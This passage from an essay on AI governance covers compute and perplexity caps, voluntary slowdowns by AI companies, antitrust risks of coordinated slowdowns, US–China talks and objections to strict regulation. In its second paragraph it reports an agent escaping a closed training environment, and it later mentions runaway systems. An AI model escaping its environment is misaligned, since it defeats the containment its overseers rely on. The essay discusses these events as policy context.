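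Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. If the same held for METR's time horizon, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about seven, which was the average between 2019 and 2025. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, especially if a cap led companies to focus entirely on the later stages.

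Companies have also slowed down on their own, though not by much. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. OpenAI argues that individual companies' efforts will not be enough without shared standards on when to slow or stop.

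Shared standards carry a legal risk because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

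Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use an exemption to protect their profits. Companies that each adopted the same limit separately would probably face less legal risk, but any of them could abandon it. A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem.

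### Washington and Beijing

American federal policy on AI regulation has been mixed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026 he announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

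The United States and China have at least begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

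The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps. It requires no inspections and reveals few secrets, and it could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. The usefulness of the statements about control is harder to assess, because neither specifies what a government would have to do differently.

### The case against strict rules

A rule that delays a dangerous model also delays whatever good the model would have done. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an unbuilt model would have helped. Waiting for a better diagnostic system is also harder for a country with few doctors than for a rich country with good hospitals.

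Strict rules tend to favour large companies. A US$5 million safety audit would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns US$10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns US$10 million. Large companies can also send experts to help write the rules. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some forms of governance could entrench the leading companies while appearing to promote responsible behaviour. The cartel they propose is open to the same criticism, because it would set stricter rules for non-members than for members.

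Regulation also gives power to the regulator. An agency that can see what every large data centre is running, and can switch it off, would be useful to a government that wanted to silence critics or reward a loyal company. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. An international agency with such control over all advanced AI would come close to the singleton that Bostrom described, with no outside power to correct it.

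These objections apply more strongly to some rules than to others. Requiring a bank to let people contest a refusal is a small burden and gives the state hardly any new power. Licensing every large training run is a much greater burden, and only the prospect of an irreversible disaster would justify it. Even then, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves, and would limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Most researchers and small companies would never be inspected. But as software improves, smaller collections of chips will be able to do more, and governments will have to either extend inspections to more people or accept that they cover less of the danger.
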